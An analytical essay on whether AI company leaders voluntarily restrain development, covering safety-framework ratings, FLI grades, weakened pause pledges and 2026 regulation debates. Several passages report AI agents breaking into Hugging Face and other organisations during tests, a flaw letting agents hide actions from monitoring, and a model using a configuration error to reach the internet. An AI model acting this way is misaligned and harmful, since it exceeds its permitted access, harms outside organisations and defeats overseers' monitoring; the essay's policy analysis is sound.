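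SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, studied the other twelve frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. They took their standards partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers concede may be natural for a field with so little practice.

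They also found the wording so vague that outsiders often could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends paying outside reviewers to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. It identified only two companies that had committed to such reviews, Anthropic and G42.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

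The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has graded AI companies since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weigh as they saw fit, and FLI averaged the grades.

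Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades by area:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
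|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The companies did worst on existential safety, the one area where their leaders' own lives are at stake. This is some evidence against the claim that elite self-interest prevents catastrophe, although ensuring existential safety is also harder than publishing a report, and nobody yet knows how to do it well.

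The graders are not neutral. One grader, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit companies that let anyone download and change their models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so they may be doing more on safety than the experts could see. eWeek cautions that a grade does not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

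Even the better grades are weak evidence that companies take care voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The Future of Life Institute noticed that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

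### The promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This promise was in its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

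OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute adds that some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. This finding depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Anthropic's condition closely resembles the race model, in which only a team with a comfortable lead can take full precautions. The company could argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful one would develop the technology first. That may well be true, but it means Anthropic's wish to survive makes it stop only when its rivals are far enough behind.

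Money is part of the rivalry. In his January essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", as Quartz noted.

Yet in the months when it gave up this promise, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. In April the company released it only to a few trusted organisations. Amodei later said that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is probably the best example of a company accepting a loss for the sake of caution before an accident. However, only Anthropic can say how much it lost. It also delayed only a release, while the promise it had dropped was about development.

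### The break-ins of July

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public during the period of these tests.

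OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Business Today reported in *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects to work on security. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

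Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves, though outsiders did check some of OpenAI's security. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

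### September

Employees of leading AI companies addressed the pace of AI development in an open letter in July, and their companies' leaders took up the issue in September. On 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI wanted binding regulation. Three days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

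Within nine hours, the heads of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them and implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, though he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month.

Companies can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, so their later actions are better evidence. On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after a pause of eleven days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because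 in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No law enforces it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the government and the companies agreed at a follow-up meeting in December that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The promises of 2023 had no such timetable,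 so outsiders will find it easier to check whether the companies have kept the new ones.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In early November, an outside group said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The Washington Post had recently reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

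On 30 November Amodei answered with a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, and OpenAI's eleven days were about an eighth.

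Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted better safeguards and was moving dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei also said that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and he admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time.

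Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A month later, with the shares on sale, Amodei presented the delay as responsible conduct. The share price rose on the day the essay came out, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

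Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law. That risk is a better reason to believe in the delay than anything in the essay.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone. Some of the difference may be bargaining, or a wish to test the rule first, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment. But it may also roughly reflect how much caution Anthropic gives up because of competition.

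### What the companies asked governments to do

OpenAI's leaders had asked for outside control long before the break-ins. In 2023 they suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, and that an international authority should inspect the largest projects. They also wanted governments to leave smaller models alone. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI may have mixed motives, since such rules would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

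Others in the industry wanted less. That same month President Trump signed an order that let companies voluntarily submit their models for government testing. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for several days beforehand presidential adviser David Sacks, Musk and others seemed to have successfully lobbied against even this (*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). In September, Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' conduct and positions on legislation warranted.

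By the end of November, several companies were asking for limits on themselves. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and to let the government block a model's training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports all of these positions, along with Sacks's reply that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can afford fixed costs that makers of small custom models cannot.

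Sacks may be right about the costs, but Amodei's request that the government be able to stop Anthropic's own releases counts against a purely selfish motive. He has also opposed attempts to stop states from passing stricter laws, and he says that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. But he also supports three bills to restrict exports of AI technology such as advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and his requests place no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts.

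In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They would measure a model partly by its perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it. The company wants a common measure because, it says, it has been making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

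### The hopeful reading

Muehlhauser's argument for hope began with the premise that visible signals would come before human-level AI. The break-ins of July were such signals. Unlike Midgley, who explained away the deaths of refinery workers, company leaders responded within weeks by stopping some training, before anyone had been killed. OpenAI later withheld a finished model that it could have sold.

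The hopeful reading requires only enlightened self-interest from leaders. They may have seen agents escape from a test and concluded that a more capable system could one day escape for good and endanger their own families. Christiano's case for optimism also depends on small failures hurting the companies responsible. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure and has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

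Amodei believes rivalry can even spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this makes others race too. The story about recruits comes from Amodei, but researchers could check whether companies changed their policies soon after losing candidates to Anthropic.

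### The sceptical reading

The companies mostly acted after the harm was done. Anthropic's tests had gone wrong as early as April, and OpenAI's second pause in September followed another escape. Acting afterward is tolerable when an accident means a break-in at a company that can repair its systems, but it offers no protection if the first accident leaves no one able to respond.

Leaders who all stood to die in a catastrophe also behaved very differently. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company an F. Zuckerberg had as much to lose as Amodei, but he did not think the industry had to slow down. Something other than self-preservation must explain these differences, perhaps what each man believes about the danger or how far his company is behind.

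The leaders' requests for regulation also count against the claim. If they thought fear of death would keep every laboratory careful, they would not need inspectors or a government that could halt their training. An optimist can reply that a leader who understood her own interests would ask for a law, since it lets her be careful without losing the race. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim to one that elites will get somebody else to restrain them, and whether that works depends on Congress.

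According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Only one Republican backed the bill, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the pace of 2026, the companies would have released several more generations of models by then.

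### Pressure from outside

These companies had reasons besides fear of catastrophe to be cautious. According to Ya Libnan, by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An executive might slow down to keep these employees, whatever he believed about extinction. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a serious accident just before the sale would have been very expensive.

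The threat of government action had also become more credible. In June the government stopped Anthropic for more than two weeks from releasing Mythos to foreigners. The Democrats' victories in the November elections and growing public concern then made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. Companies that expect a law have a reason to look responsible while legislators write it. The chemical industry and the nuclear operators both set up their own rules under similar pressure. By the autumn, most of the conditions that Loke found behind successful self-restraint were present, including a credible threat of government action.

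Comparing the companies' behaviour over time does not clearly separate these motives. Up to June 2026, when the pressure was weaker, four leading companies loosened their pledges to pause, and from July onwards two of them paused. If their leaders' fear of death had stayed the same, something else must have caused the change. But the break-ins in July made the danger more visible and also brought in journalists and legislators, so a leader who cared only about survival would have changed course then too. An expensive precaution that a company kept secret from the public, its staff and the government would be much clearer evidence of self-interest, but outsiders would not know about it.
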